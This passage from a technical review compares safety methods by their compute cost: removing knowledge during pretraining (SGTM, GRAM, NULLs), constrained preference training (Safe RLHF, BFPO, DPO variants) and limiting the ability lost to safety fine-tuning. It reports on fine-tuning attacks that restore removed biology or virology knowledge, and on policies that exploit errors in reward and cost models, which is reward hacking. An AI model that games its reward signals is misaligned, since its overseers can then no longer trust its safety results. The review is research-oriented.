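| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

SGTM removed the most biology knowledge and preserved far more of the neighbouring sciences than the strict filter. It slowed general learning by 5 or 6 percent (the paper gives both figures). Its disadvantage is larger compared with filtering, because the compute saved on biology went to training the filtered models on more text about other subjects. On general knowledge, the weak filter performed as well as the baseline would with 110 percent of its compute, and SGTM performed as well as the baseline would with 95 percent. By this measure, SGTM needs about 16 percent more compute to match the weak filter.

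Whether the extra removal justifies this drawback depends on how much harm the remaining errors can do. The weak filter already set biology back twentyfold and barely affected medicine, so it seems the better choice in this experiment. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that these results might make filtering seem practical, but they argue that frontier models learn more from each example and could acquire a dangerous ability from the few documents that a filter misses. The experiment cannot test that argument because its model has only 254 million parameters.

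The team also fine-tuned the models on an equal mix of biology and other text until they predicted biology as well as the baseline. The SGTM model and the strict filter model each required 92 million tokens of biology, and the weak filter model required 85 million. A model treated with RMU, the unlearning method described earlier, required only 13 million. The full Wikipedia corpus contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so an attacker would need about two-thirds as much to undo SGTM.

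SGTM may still remove some knowledge only superficially. Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with filtered models that had equally good general knowledge. The SGTM model's biology loss fell faster at first than the weak-filter model's, but the decline then slowed, and both models needed about the same number of steps to recover fully.

### One model with several removable modules

One SGTM run could in principle provide both a complete model for vetted users and a reduced one for everyone else. But in the main experiment, the complete model was also poor at biology, with a compute penalty of 85 percent before the deletion. Reserving more MLP units and letting biology data update some of the shared parameters lowered this penalty to 30 percent. These changes also weakened the removal, as the penalty after deletion fell from 99 to 88 percent.

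Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) to provide many versions of a model from one training run. GRAM adds several small MLPs, or modules, beside the main MLP in every block, with one module for each sensitive subject. The layer's output is the sum of the active parts:

output = core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + m₂ × module₂(x) + …

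Here x is the input to the layer, and each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. In a mixture-of-experts model, the network learns where to send each token, whereas in GRAM the label on the data determines which module is active during training. The rules are:

- On a batch about a sensitive subject, the core and the matching module both make the prediction. The module always learns from the batch. The core and the other shared parameters learn from it only some of the time, with a probability that the developer sets.
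- On a general batch, the core always learns. Sometimes a randomly chosen module is also active and learns with it, so that general ability doesn't depend on which modules are on.
- On an unlabelled batch, the core and all the modules are active and learn.

The probability in the first rule controls the trade-off between ability and removal. Roland and colleagues varied it in a 26-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, where the "sensitive" subjects were topics such as alien encounters. The compute ratio was 0.90 on general stories and 0.69 on removed topics when the shared parameters never learned from the removed topics, and 0.97 and 0.89 when they always did. For experiments on realistic subjects, the team chose a probability of 0.5, so the shared parameters learned from half of the sensitive batches.

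### How closely GRAM matches filtering

The main comparison on the stories used a probability of 0.3. The table gives compute ratios for GRAM, filtering and MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about unwanted text. The last column shows the ratios after the team fine-tuned each model on 128 text samples from each removed topic.

| Method | General stories | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
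|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, five models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM, one model | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM closely matched filtering, but neither method removed much. Most of what a small model needs to predict a story about aliens is ordinary English, which it learns from the other stories.

Roland and colleagues then trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added 40 million tokens for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a stand-in for specialised or proprietary code. GRAM again performed similarly to filtering on general text, retained subjects and removed subjects. Fine-tuning reversed most of MaxEnt's effect but much less of GRAM's or filtering's.

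This experiment compared five configurations, one without any of the four subjects and four with a single subject each. Filtering needed five training runs. GRAM needed one, which used the same compute as the baseline and a fifth of the total for filtering. The modules made each step on sensitive text take slightly more compute, so the team shortened training a little to compensate. A GRAM model is also easier to deploy than five filtered models. Its four modules add 197 million parameters, about a quarter of the original model's size, whereas the filtered models need five complete sets of weights.

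GRAM saves no training compute for a developer who needs a single filtered model, but it saves half for one who needs two versions. Roland and colleagues point out that four modules allow sixteen configurations, which would take sixteen training runs with filtering. They tested modules one at a time and with all four on, and virology performance was about the same in both cases. They did not train sixteen filtered models for comparison.

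### Larger models and missing labels

To test how GRAM scales, the team trained models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, increasing the data in proportion. GRAM's results stayed close to filtering's at every size, and the gap between retained and removed subjects widened as the models grew. However, the team trained only one filtered model at each size, which kept virology, so the claim that GRAM uses a fifth of the compute at these scales relies on an estimate of what five such models would have required. They also ran each method only once at the two largest sizes.

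At 5 billion parameters, GRAM did better on virology than the trend predicted. Roland and colleagues attribute this to a change in how they combined gradients from small batches. In smaller models, gradients from general text diluted the modules' updates, so the team repeated the sensitive text three or four times to compensate. They fixed the dilution for the 5-billion-parameter run but kept the extra repetition, so the improvement is probably not an effect of scale.

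The apparent improvement in resistance to fine-tuning is also hard to interpret. The attack used about 500,000 tokens per subject at every model size, although larger models had trained on far more data, so it became weaker relative to the original training as models grew. It was also far smaller than the 305-million-token attack that O'Brien and colleagues used against their filtered models.

GRAM's clearest advantage over filtering appeared when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues removed half the labels from the training data of 400-million-parameter models. Filtering had to treat all unlabelled text as harmless, and its compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.85. GRAM's was 0.60, with a small drop on general text from 0.99 to 0.96. This result agrees with the absorption that Shilov and colleagues found.

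The team tested only the configuration with every module off, so the result doesn't show how well the modules learned their subjects from partly labelled data. They also chose which labels would be missing without regard to content. A real classifier is more likely to miss unusual or ambiguous documents, and modules trained on typical examples may absorb such documents less well. Roland and colleagues list errors of this kind as an open question.

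### Low-rank adapters as a simpler alternative

A developer can also train one model on filtered data and then add the sensitive subjects back separately. Roland and colleagues did this with low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of added weights that are trained while the original weights stay frozen. They trained one adapter per subject, each with as many parameters as a GRAM module, and kept the total compute the same.

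In the 800-million-parameter experiment, the adapters matched GRAM and filtering, and they performed similarly to filtering at sizes up to 5 billion parameters. This weakens the case for GRAM's more complicated training. A developer can also add an adapter for a new subject after pretraining, while GRAM needs modules for its subjects from the start.

Using all four adapters at once lowered performance in every category, while GRAM's modules combined without a noticeable loss. The reason is unclear, because neither method trained on labelled text with all its modules or adapters active at once. The shape of the added parameters does not seem to explain the difference. In a separate test at 100 million parameters, GRAM performed about equally well with MLP modules and with low-rank adapters, which suggests that the training procedure matters more.

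Adapters also did no better than filtering when half the labels were missing. Both had a compute ratio of 0.85 on removed subjects. The filtered model had already learned from the unlabelled text before the adapters were added, so they could not absorb any of it. Adapters therefore suit a developer with good labels and customers who each need one subject. GRAM is more useful when labels are poor or customers need combinations of subjects. Roland and colleagues add that their small amounts of specialised data favoured adapters, which may lack the capacity to learn a subject from much more text.

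### Removing one source among millions

GRAM needs a module for every subject, which becomes impractical when a developer wants to be able to remove any single document. Ghosal and colleagues designed natively unlearnable language models (NULLs) for this case. Each MLP layer has 500 shared units and a pool of 8,000 others. Every source, such as a Wikipedia article, activates its own set of 100 units from the pool. A random number generator seeded with the article's title chooses the set. The sets overlap, so the number of sources can far exceed the number of units.

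The team trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. To remove an article, they activated the units of the most similar article in place of its own. The model then lost most facts that appeared only in the removed article and kept those that other articles also contained, much like a model retrained without it. In a second experiment, they removed the Harry Potter books. The model relearned the books about as fast as a model that had never read them would learn them. By contrast, fewer than 10 steps of fine-tuning reversed a standard unlearning method.

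NULLs performed about as well as an ordinary transformer with the same number of parameters on four general benchmarks. However, they don't reduce computation, because the published code calculates all 8,500 units in a layer and then sets 7,900 of them to zero.

The method is better suited to copyright and privacy than to dangerous knowledge. Facts that recur across many sources accumulate in the shared units, so removing one virology paper would leave most virology in place. A developer could treat all virology texts as one source, but would have to do so before training. *LACUNA* (2026) describes another use of masked updates, in which researchers place personal data in known parameters to check whether unlearning methods find those parameters.

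### Post-training and deployment

All these experiments stop at pretraining or simple fine-tuning. Roland and colleagues do not know whether instruction tuning or RL would strengthen or weaken the separation between modules. Post-training a complete model could, for example, store in the core some of the knowledge meant for the modules.

Post-training each configuration separately might avoid this and would preserve most of the compute saving. If post-training takes 10 percent as much compute as pretraining, five configurations would need as much compute as 1.5 pretraining runs, while five filtered models with the same post-training would need as much as 5.5.

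It is also unclear whether deletion would make a frontier model safe. The evidence is mainly loss on stand-ins such as Wikipedia biology and published virology papers, and Shilov and colleagues considered their models too small for meaningful tests of dangerous abilities. Roland and colleagues measured the widening gap against a baseline of the same size, and their larger models were still better in absolute terms at the removed subjects than their smaller ones. Shilov and colleagues also expect SGTM to be as vulnerable as filtering when a user supplies the missing information in a prompt.

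Roland and colleagues worked with Anthropic, which had not applied GRAM to its production models as of July 2026. They expect that doing so would take significant engineering effort and add complexity that developers may prefer to avoid.

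## Preference training under a safety constraint

Pretraining largely determines what a model knows, while post-training has more influence on which requests it will answer. In preference training, people choose the better of two answers, and the developer trains the model to write answers like the ones they chose. The two main goals, helpfulness and harmlessness, often conflict, because the most detailed answer to a dangerous question is usually the most harmful, and a refusal doesn't help the user. Handling the two goals separately takes extra models and compute, so researchers have looked for ways to do it with less.

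### PPO and its four models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer uses a reward model to train the policy on this objective:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(policy, reference)

Here x is a prompt, y is the policy's answer, r is the reward model's score and E is an average over prompts and answers. The KL divergence measures how much the policy's probabilities differ from the reference model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty on that difference.

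The standard algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Each step works as follows:

1. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each answer, and the reference model supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty.
3. A value model, or critic, predicts at each token what score the answer will eventually get. The gap between the result and the prediction is the token's advantage.
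4. An update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. PPO limits each change. With a limit of 0.2, the policy gains nothing from raising a token's probability by more than 20 percent.

PPO holds four models in memory and trains two of them, the policy and the value model. *RLHF in an SFT Way* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) links this arrangement to PPO's high compute use and tendency to become unstable.

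### What GRPO and DPO remove

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the value model and instead compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers that the policy generates for the same prompt. If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, so the update makes the first answer more likely and the others less likely. If all four get the same score, the policy learns nothing from them and the compute used to generate them is wasted. Extensions of GRPO include gradient projections that protect other abilities and reward terms that discourage long answers.

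Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the value model, the reward model and the writing of new answers. It relies on a formula for the policy that maximises the RLHF objective:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies them by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(x) scales the results so that they add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. Z is the same for two answers to one prompt, so it cancels when they are compared, and the policy can take the place of the reward model. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the loss is:

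loss = −log σ(β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)])

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the expression inside σ is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer by 2 and lowered that of the rejected answer by 3, the expression is 0.5 and the loss is 0.47.

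DPO needs only a fixed dataset and two models. But each pair of responses in the dataset has only one marked as preferred, so the developer has to decide in advance whether to prefer a helpful but harmful answer or a refusal.

### Safe RLHF

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) collected separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Annotators checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked pairs of answers to the same prompt, separately for each quality. For a question about how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher than a refusal for helpfulness but lower for harmlessness.

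The helpfulness rankings train a reward model in the usual way. The harmlessness rankings train a cost model, which gives more harmful answers higher scores. Rankings only determine the differences between scores, so the cost model also trains on the safe and unsafe labels, which set the boundary between the two at zero. The policy then has a constrained objective:

maximise E[r] subject to E[c] ≤ d

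Here c is the cost and d is the highest average cost the developer will accept. (Dai and colleagues write d with the opposite sign.) The Lagrangian method turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight, the multiplier λ:

minimise over λ ≥ 0, maximise over the policy: E[r] − λ × (E[c] − d)

Training alternates between updating the policy and updating λ. In its simplest form, the second update is:

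new λ = max(0, λ + η × (average cost − d))

The step size η controls how fast λ changes. The penalty grows while answers are too harmful on average and shrinks once they are safer than required.

Suppose the reference model gives one of two answers to a prompt, each with probability 1/2. One is helpful but harmful, with a reward of 4 and a cost of 1.5. The other is a refusal, with a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. Let β = 1, d = 0 and η = 0.5, and suppose the policy reaches its optimum before each update of λ.

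| Update | λ before | Share of harmful answers | Average cost | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 95% | 1.38 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 78% | 0.95 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 52% | 0.30 | 1.32 |

Further updates bring λ to 1.36, where the average cost is zero. In practice, the policy takes only a small step between updates, so λ responds to a policy that is still changing and can overshoot.

Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of this training on Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. In each round, they collected new answers and human labels, trained new reward and cost models, and ran more RL. From the second round, they also attacked the model to find prompts that still drew harmful answers. Human evaluators found the final model both more helpful and less harmful than the original.

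### What the constraint adds to compute

With PPO, the constraint requires a cost model and a second critic to predict costs. The table compares the methods when every model has the same number of parameters, P. It uses the per-token compute counts from the background section, 2P for a forward pass and 6P for training. The memory figures are based on a common set-up in which a trained model needs 16 bytes per parameter and a frozen one needs 2.

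| Method | Trained models | Frozen models | Memory with 7 billion parameters each | Compute per answer token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | policy, value | reference, reward | 252 GB | 20P |
| GRPO | policy | reference, reward | 140 GB | 12P |
| DPO | policy | reference | 126 GB | 8P |
| Safe RLHF with PPO | policy, value, cost critic | reference, reward, cost | 378 GB | 30P |

The constraint therefore adds 50 percent to both compute and memory. Smaller scoring models and critics reduce this overhead. If each is a thirtieth of the policy's size, as InstructGPT's reward model was, the constraint adds about 3 percent to compute. A developer using GRPO needs neither critic, so a full-sized cost model raises compute from 12P to 14P, or 17 percent.

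These figures are for a single run. A developer who instead chooses a fixed λ by trial and error has to repeat the run for each value, which can easily use more compute than the extra models do.

### Finding the multiplier before training

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, avoid both the repeated runs and the alternating updates. For a fixed λ, the constrained problem is ordinary RLHF with the reward r − λc. The formula behind DPO then gives the best policy directly:

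π_λ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × exp((r − λc) / β)

This policy is a reweighted version of the reference model, so a developer can predict its average cost without training it:

1. Sample answers to many prompts from the reference model, and score them with the reward and cost models.
2. For a trial value of λ, weight each answer by exp((r − λc)/β), scale the weights to add up to 1 for each prompt, and calculate the weighted average cost.
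3. Adjust λ until this average equals d.
4. Train the policy once with the reward r − λc.

In the two-answer example, an average cost of zero requires 40 percent harmful answers and 60 percent refusals. The ratio of their weights is exp(3 − 2.5λ), which must equal 0.4/0.6, so λ = 1.36. The alternating updates approach the same value, but they require retraining the policy at every step.

Huang and colleagues carry out the search by minimising what they call the dual function:

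D(λ) = β × E_x[log E_ref[exp((r − λ(c − d)) / β)]]

The inner average is over the reference model's answers. D has only one variable for each constraint, and it is convex, so a search can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one. Its slope is d minus the weighted average cost, so the minimum is where the policy just meets the limit. If the policy is already safe enough without a penalty, the best λ is zero.

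Collecting the samples still takes compute. To illustrate the method, Huang and colleagues used 128 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Generating an answer and scoring it with two full-sized models takes 6P per token, so these 128,000 answers take as much compute as about 25,600 answers in Safe RLHF. However, the developer can reuse the scores for other values of β and d, and may need far fewer samples to estimate a single number.

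The prediction depends on how well the samples cover good answers. With β = 0.1, a difference of 3 in reward changes the relative weight of two answers by a factor of e^30, or about 10 trillion, so a few answers can dominate the average. The formula also describes the best possible policy, which a trained network may not match. A developer should therefore measure the average cost again after training.

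Du and colleagues use the same formula to avoid RL. They fine-tune the policy on existing answers and weight each one by exp(r/β), scaled by an estimate of Z. They report better helpfulness and harmlessness than with DPO, and training more than five times as fast as with GRPO. However, estimating Z takes extra computation that is easy to overlook, because it involves scoring every answer in a batch against every prompt. A batch of 8 prompts needs 64 passes through each of the reference and reward models.

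### Combining both preferences in one loss

Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, combined helpfulness and safety in a single supervised loss. Their method, BFPO, needs neither a reward model nor a cost model. Each pair in the data has a helpfulness ranking and a safety label for each answer. Where y_1 is the more helpful answer and y_2 the less helpful one, the loss is:

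loss = (log[π(y_1|x) / π_ref(y_1|x)] − log[π(y_2|x) / π_ref(y_2|x)] − g/τ)²

The safety labels determine the target g, and τ sets its scale:

| More helpful answer | Less helpful answer | g |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 1 |
| Safe | Safe | 0.5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | −0.5 |
| Unsafe | Safe | −1 |

A positive target favours the more helpful answer. If both answers are unsafe, the target favours the less helpful one because it probably gives less dangerous detail. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with suitable constants, the loss has the same optimum as RLHF with a particular combination of the two rewards.

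They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 30,000 helpfulness pairs and 30,000 safety pairs. One of their baselines was IPO, a variant of DPO whose squared loss has a fixed target. In the table, helpfulness is a win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark, and harmlessness is the share of harmless answers to prompts that invite harmful ones.

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness data only | 11.0% | 62.9% |
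| DPO, safety data only | 4.3% | 96.9% |
| DPO, both | 14.7% | 39.7% |
| IPO, both | 13.2% | 89.8% |
| BFPO, both | 13.3% | 95.2% |

Mixing the two datasets made the DPO model less harmless than training on helpfulness data alone. IPO closed most of the gap without changing the labels. Zhang and colleagues drew equal numbers of safety and helpfulness examples in each batch and lowered all the targets by 0.5, which seems to account for BFPO's remaining advantage. Without these changes, BFPO scored 88.8 percent on harmlessness, slightly below IPO, although it was more helpful.

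Zhang and colleagues claim that BFPO achieves the same level of safety as more labour-intensive methods with less than 10 percent of the compute and human effort. The evidence for this is weak:

- They compare the amount of training data and the number of rounds, and do not measure the compute of the other methods. BFPO took about 24 GPU-hours, plus another 24 for the supervised fine-tuning before it.
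- They count 30,000 examples for BFPO and 300,000 for Beaver, the model trained with Safe RLHF. Including BFPO's helpfulness data would double its share from 10 to 20 percent.
- The models started from different base models. BFPO's much higher helpfulness score, 13.3 percent against Beaver's 1.0, may largely reflect the strength of Mistral-7B.
- BFPO's safety data came from the human-labelled dataset that Dai and colleagues had built. The saving in human effort is real for anyone who can reuse such data, but somebody had to label it first.

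BFPO also has no explicit limit on harm. Instead, the constant subtracted from the targets controls the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 increased harmlessness from 95.2 to 96.7 percent and cut the helpfulness score from 13.3 to 7.2. A developer who wants a particular safety level has to train several models to find the right constant, though each takes little compute.

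### A fixed penalty

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, kept PPO and the cost model but stopped adjusting λ. Their objective penalises the policy only when the average cost exceeds the limit:

maximise E[r] − λ × max(0, E[c] − d)

Unlike the ordinary Lagrangian penalty, the fixed penalty doesn't reward a policy for being safer than required, so training can focus on helpfulness once the policy is within the limit. Pandit and colleagues prove that the average cost exceeds the limit d by at most ε if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible reward. The proof also requires that the policy's average reward is never negative.

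The guarantee can require a very large λ. If rewards go up to 10 and the developer accepts an excess of 0.1, λ must be at least 100. Pandit and colleagues instead chose a moderate value by experiment. When they set λ to 30, the cost model rated all the answers as safe, but many became much less helpful. Choosing a good value may therefore take several runs, which an adjustable λ was meant to avoid.

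Using a fixed penalty removes the multiplier update, but this saves almost no compute per step because the update is arithmetic on a single number. Any substantial saving would have to come from more stable training that needs fewer steps or restarts.

Pandit and colleagues also replaced the cost model with one trained on 2,500 answers labelled safe or unsafe. In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, their model had a win rate of 59 percent against Safe RLHF for harmlessness and 54 percent for helpfulness. Since they changed the cost model and the penalty together, these results don't show how much the penalty contributed. They list separating the two effects as future work.

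### The value of fresh answers

PPO and GRPO train on answers that the current policy has just generated, known as on-policy data. DPO and BFPO usually train on a fixed dataset of answers. As the policy changes, that dataset includes fewer of the policy's current mistakes.

In *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*, Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025) compared four ways to train for safety. In their online version of DPO, the policy generates eight new answers to each prompt in every pass through the data, and a reward model scores them. Their own method, re-ranked DPO, samples answers only once, before training. Small classifiers then use the policy's internal activations to estimate which answer in each pair is safer, and training adjusts how strongly it favours that answer.

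The table gives the share of unsafe answers, averaged over three benchmarks and two automatic judges. The published Qwen averages for supervised fine-tuning and re-ranked DPO do not match the individual scores, so the table uses recalculated values.

| Method | Reported FLOP, 7B models | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1× | 28.0% | 25.0% | 25.6% |
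| DPO | 2× | 25.7% | 25.7% | 10.8% |
| Re-ranked DPO | 2.1× | 21.4% | 24.6% | 7.2% |
| Online DPO | 688× | 17.1% | 22.6% | 4.8% |

Online training gave the safest model in all three cases, and for Qwen it more than halved DPO's rate of unsafe answers. The benefit was smaller for the 13-billion-parameter model, where ordinary DPO did no better than supervised fine-tuning.

The figure of 688 greatly overstates the compute online training needs. Deng and colleagues count 256 forward passes for each new answer because they assume the model reprocesses the whole text for every token it writes. Standard software stores the intermediate results for earlier tokens, so writing an answer takes about as much arithmetic as one forward pass over the finished text.

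Supervised fine-tuning takes the equivalent of 3 forward passes per prompt, so 688 times as much is about 2,065 passes. Writing the eight answers takes 8 × 256 = 2,048 of them. If each answer takes one pass instead, the total falls to 25, about 8 times as much as supervised fine-tuning and 4 times as much as DPO. The difference in GPU-hours would be larger, since processors are less efficient when they generate text token by token.

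This correction also changes the claimed compute saving of about 300-fold for re-ranked DPO. Deng and colleagues counted the sampling in their own method as a single forward pass. If sampling in online DPO is counted the same way, the saving is closer to fourfold. A fair comparison would also give DPO the extra compute, for example to train on more preference pairs, but Deng and colleagues did not test this.

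A single batch of fresh answers may provide much of the benefit. Zhang and colleagues had Zephyr, a model already trained with DPO, write two answers to each of 9,000 harmful prompts. They kept about 1,500 prompts that drew harmful answers and used automatic classifiers to label the answers. Ten minutes of BFPO training on four GPUs raised the model's harmlessness from 62.9 to 88.8 percent. DPO on the same data reached 74.4 percent, so both the data and the loss contributed to the gain.

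### Safety on average

Dai and colleagues first required every answer to have a cost of at most zero. They relaxed this to a limit on the average cost because RL can't easily guarantee that every possible answer is safe. Under an average limit, very safe answers can offset harmful ones. In the earlier example, the policy meets the limit of zero while giving the harmful answer 40 percent of the time, because each refusal has a cost of −1.

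One-shot dualisation has the same weakness because it solves the same problem, only with less computation. Pandit and colleagues criticise Safe RLHF for guaranteeing safety only on average, but their own limit is also an average. They argue that enforcing the limit on every answer would make training brittle.

A milder alternative is to calculate the penalty for each answer before averaging, as E[max(0, c − d)], so that refusals no longer offset harmful answers. In the example, a λ of 4 would reduce the share of harmful answers to about 5 percent. The change adds no compute because it affects only how the software combines the scores. But errors in the cost model would do more damage, since each harmless answer it wrongly flags would bring a penalty.

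*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes other successors to Safe RLHF. HC-RLHF replaces the limit on average cost with a safety guarantee that holds with high probability. RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, because a model can have a low average cost and still give some very harmful answers.

Developers can also screen answers when the model is in use. Pandit and colleagues had their model write ten answers to each prompt and chose one using the reward and the per-answer penalty. More than 90 percent of the chosen answers were safe, compared with 60 percent for Safe RLHF. By Leike's measure, the nine extra answers are an inference tax of 900 percent on every request.

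### Optimising an imperfect score

A reward model only approximates human judgement, so a policy trained to earn higher scores also finds answers that score well because of the reward model's mistakes. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this over-optimisation by using a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and then optimised policies against the smaller models. The scores from the smaller models kept rising, while the score from the large model rose at first and then fell. When the smaller models had more parameters, the large model's score rose further before it fell.

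Shrinking the scoring models reduces the compute overhead of a safety constraint from 50 to about 3 percent, but it also makes the models easier to exploit. The KL penalty slows over-optimisation by keeping the policy close to the reference model, though it limits how much the policy can improve.

A policy can drift towards harmful answers that the cost model misses, and it becomes less helpful if the cost model flags harmless ones. Pandit and colleagues found many false positives in the Safe RLHF cost model, which reacted to words such as "dangerous" even in refusals. It rated only 94 of 1,000 answers from the Safe RLHF policy as safe, while human experts confirmed that at least 714 were.

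DPO still has the problem even though it removes the reward model. Its loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers' probabilities grows, so training can keep widening the gap after the answers stop improving. Deng and colleagues saw DPO's implied reward jump after about 1,000 steps while the loss dropped sharply and became unstable. They interpret this as a sign of reward hacking, but the curves alone don't show that the answers became worse. IPO and BFPO are less prone to the problem because their squared losses penalise a gap that exceeds the target.

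Over-optimisation can also make safety results look better than they are, especially when the same model guides training and judges the outcome. *BeaverTails* (2023), which applied Safe RLHF to Alpaca-7B, reports lower costs after training, but the scores come from a fixed cost model of the kind used to train the policy. Pandit and colleagues also used their own cost model, which rated 106 of their model's 120 answers to jailbreak prompts as safe, compared with 22 for Safe RLHF. Their model's 59 percent win rate in human comparisons suggests a much smaller difference, although those comparisons also included ordinary prompts.

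Retraining the reward and cost models on the policy's latest answers can correct some of the models' mistakes. Dai and colleagues did this with new human labels in each of their three rounds. A developer who trains once on a fixed dataset avoids the expense of new labels, but can't use them to find where the policy has learned to exploit errors in the old ones.

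## Limiting the abilities lost to safety fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model to refuse harmful requests changes parameters that the model also uses for unrelated tasks, so it may become worse at mathematics, factual questions or following instructions. Developers can reduce this loss by adding ordinary tasks to the training data, averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning, restricting the direction of each update, or training the model on answers it writes itself.

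### The loss in reasoning models

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured the loss in three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model five times over on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. They compared two datasets:

- In DirectRefusal, the chain of thought is always the same sentence: "I should not answer this question!"
- In SafeChain, a larger reasoning model wrote a long chain of thought for each request, which considers why the request might be harmful.

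The table shows the results for one of the models, s1.1-32B. AIME 2024 and MATH500 test mathematics, and GPQA tests graduate-level science. The last column gives the share of 1,000 harmful prompts that the model answered harmfully.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 60.4% |
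| With DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 0.8% |
| With SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but the model's average score on the three benchmarks fell from 63.4 to 32.5 percent, which is lower than the 40.8 percent it scored before any reasoning training. SafeChain lowered the average by only 7 points but left about half of the harmful answers.

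Training on SafeChain took 1.47 times as long as training on DirectRefusal (about 15 minutes on eight GPUs, compared with 10) because its examples contain more tokens. Using DirectRefusal saved roughly 0.6 GPU-hours, but the model lost 24 more points of reasoning ability. DirectRefusal also made the model much safer than SafeChain did, so the experiment doesn't show which dataset would reduce reasoning ability less at the same level of safety.

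SafeChain was less effective on the other two models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost 1 point on GPQA, but its share of harmful answers fell only from 51 to 42 percent. LIMO-32B lost 8 points and gave harmful answers slightly more often than before. With DirectRefusal, both models lost about 15 points and gave harmful answers to less than 7 percent of the prompts.

Some of the loss may come from the training settings. Huang and colleagues updated all the parameters with a learning rate of 5 × 10^-5, 50 times the rate in the projection experiments described below. They also didn't test whether the models refused harmless requests, so some of the wrong answers may have been refusals.

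### Mixing in general data and averaging weights

An older remedy is to mix general examples into the safety data, as OpenAI did with pretraining text for InstructGPT. The model then keeps training on other tasks while it learns to refuse, but the extra examples require more compute.

Averaging weights, which Lin and colleagues studied in 2023, needs almost no compute. The developer trains for safety as usual and then combines the parameters from before and after:

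new weights = (1 − α) × weights before + α × weights after

A smaller α preserves more of the original model and less of the safety training. The developer can try several values without retraining the model, but each one needs testing.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, compared both remedies with their own projection method. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 refusals and, for the mixed version, added 10,000 general examples. The table gives the means of their published scores across four safety tests and across six tests of other abilities. The time listed for averaging is the time for ordinary fine-tuning.

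| Method | Safety | Other abilities | Training time | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.8% | 56.9% | | |
| Safety fine-tuning | 85.4% | 53.7% | 1 h 49 min | 4.0 million |
| With general data | 68.4% | 52.0% | 4 h 5 min | 25.2 million |
| With weight averaging | 73.6% | 55.5% | 1 h 49 min | 4.0 million |
| With projection | 83.1% | 55.7% | 2 h 56 min | 4.4 million |

Mixing in general data produced the worst fine-tuned model on both measures and used more than six times as many tokens as safety fine-tuning alone. Much of the loss in ability came from GPQA, where the score dropped from 34 to 24 percent. The added answers came from other models and may have been worse than Qwen's own, so this result is stronger evidence against that particular data than against the method of mixing. Weight averaging recovered over half of the lost ability but lowered safety by 12 points.

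### Projecting the safety gradient

Projection removes the part of each safety update that would affect other tasks. Sun and colleagues call their version orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment (OGPSA). It works as follows:

1. Take a small set of examples for each ability to protect. The main experiments used 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss on each set. These gradients are the directions in which a small change would affect the protected abilities most.
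3. Convert them into perpendicular vectors of length 1, u₁ and u₂.
4. Subtract from each safety gradient g the parts that lie along these vectors, and update the model with what remains.

The formula for the last step is:

projected g = g − (g · u₁)u₁ − (g · u₂)u₂

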